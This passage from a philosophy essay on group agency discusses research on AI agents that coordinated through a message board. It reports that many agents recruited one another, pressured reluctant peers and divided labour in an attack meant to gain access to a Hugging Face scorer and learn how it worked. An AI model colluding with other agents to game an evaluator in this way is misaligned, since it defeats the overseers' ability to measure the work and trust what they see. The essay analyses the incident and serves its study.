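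Some conventions spread by imitation. One agent set up a mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Other agents eventually copied the idea, much as Menger's traders copied those who accepted cattle. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

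The agents also had roles. The one that started the board passed its notes to a successor, which became a major coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, often through other agents. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for volunteers to run experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own chances.

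One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A's recorded reasoning ends in favour of going ahead. Wijk and colleagues did not establish whether it ran the experiment, and they are not fully confident that they reconstructed the other agent's message correctly.

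### Was the board an agent?

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, which only stored text, from a social entity he calls "the Board". He gives four reasons for calling it an entity: it emerged without anyone designing it, it outlasted particular agents, it was one thing with many roles inside it, and agents treated what it prescribed as a reason to act. Together, the agents created an order that then constrained each of them. Grinbaum concludes that a single-agent explanation is "always incomplete". To understand why an agent did something, we also need to know what others had promised, which tasks they had passed on, and which conventions already existed.

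Explanations that look only at an agent and its original task are indeed incomplete. But everything Grinbaum wants to add is something other agents wrote or did, or something the agent believed about them. Weber and Watkins would have included these too, so this incompleteness counts against atomism but not against explanatory individualism.

Grinbaum doesn't claim the Board meets all the conditions for corporate agency. Its membership changed, it had no stable definition or unified procedure for making decisions, and there was no way to hold it responsible. He also thinks that people who retell a gradual process like this one tend to give it a founding moment, as the ancient Book of Enoch does with an oath that rebel angels swear on Mount Hermon. Newspapers soon wrote about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". He worries that once the story centers on the Board, the people who designed and supervised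 the systems will face less scrutiny.

Wijk and colleagues don't apply List's conditions, but their evidence supports his caution, because it suggests that the board as a whole doesn't meet them very well. The board had no equivalent of the directors' procedure for turning many opinions into one consistent view. When agents disagreed about why their sessions kept restarting, some dropped theories that didn't fit the evidence, but nothing settled what the board believed. There is also no clear case in which the board held a view that most agents rejected. The small team with the missing file is a better candidate for a group agent, because its members had rules about who could act and who could object, and D waited for the others when it could have acted at once.

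*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with a view based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals coordinate their intentions. A view like this fits much of what happened on the board. Each agent wanted to pass its own task, found that others could help, and followed conventions because they prevented collisions. Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 seemed to want access to the scorer or information about it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and Grinbaum points out that an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

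Some of the agreement may not have required a group. Rovane argues that if each citizen could reach the same political principles by reasoning separately, as Rousseau and John Rawls imagined, their common will barely counts as group agency. Many agents on the board may have been copies of the same model with similar instructions. If so, they may have agreed largely because they reasoned alike, though nobody has tested this.

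Evidence for a group agent, rather than many cooperating individuals, is hard to find because the agents' own interests mostly matched the group's. The most informative cases are those in which the two conflicted. One agent still had a very large budget for its own task when others pressed it to end its run early for an experiment. It eventually agreed, partly because it thought its own chances might already be close to zero. Another agent had invented an experiment that could show the rest how the scorer worked, but when its own run was about to end, it cancelled its version because the risk to its own task was too great.

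Jørgensen and colleagues' definition suggests a better test, in which researchers would run a similar collective in a sealed environment and change what the agents know or which of them are present. On 12 July the runs of all the attack's main coordinators ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The effort may have depended on those agents, but the drop could also have happened because the attack had failed to produce useful information about the scorer. If researchers removed only the coordinators and other agents took over their work, a model that treats the collective as having a single goal might predict the result better than a model of each agent's separate interests. If the work stopped, researchers would need to know which agents had been doing it.
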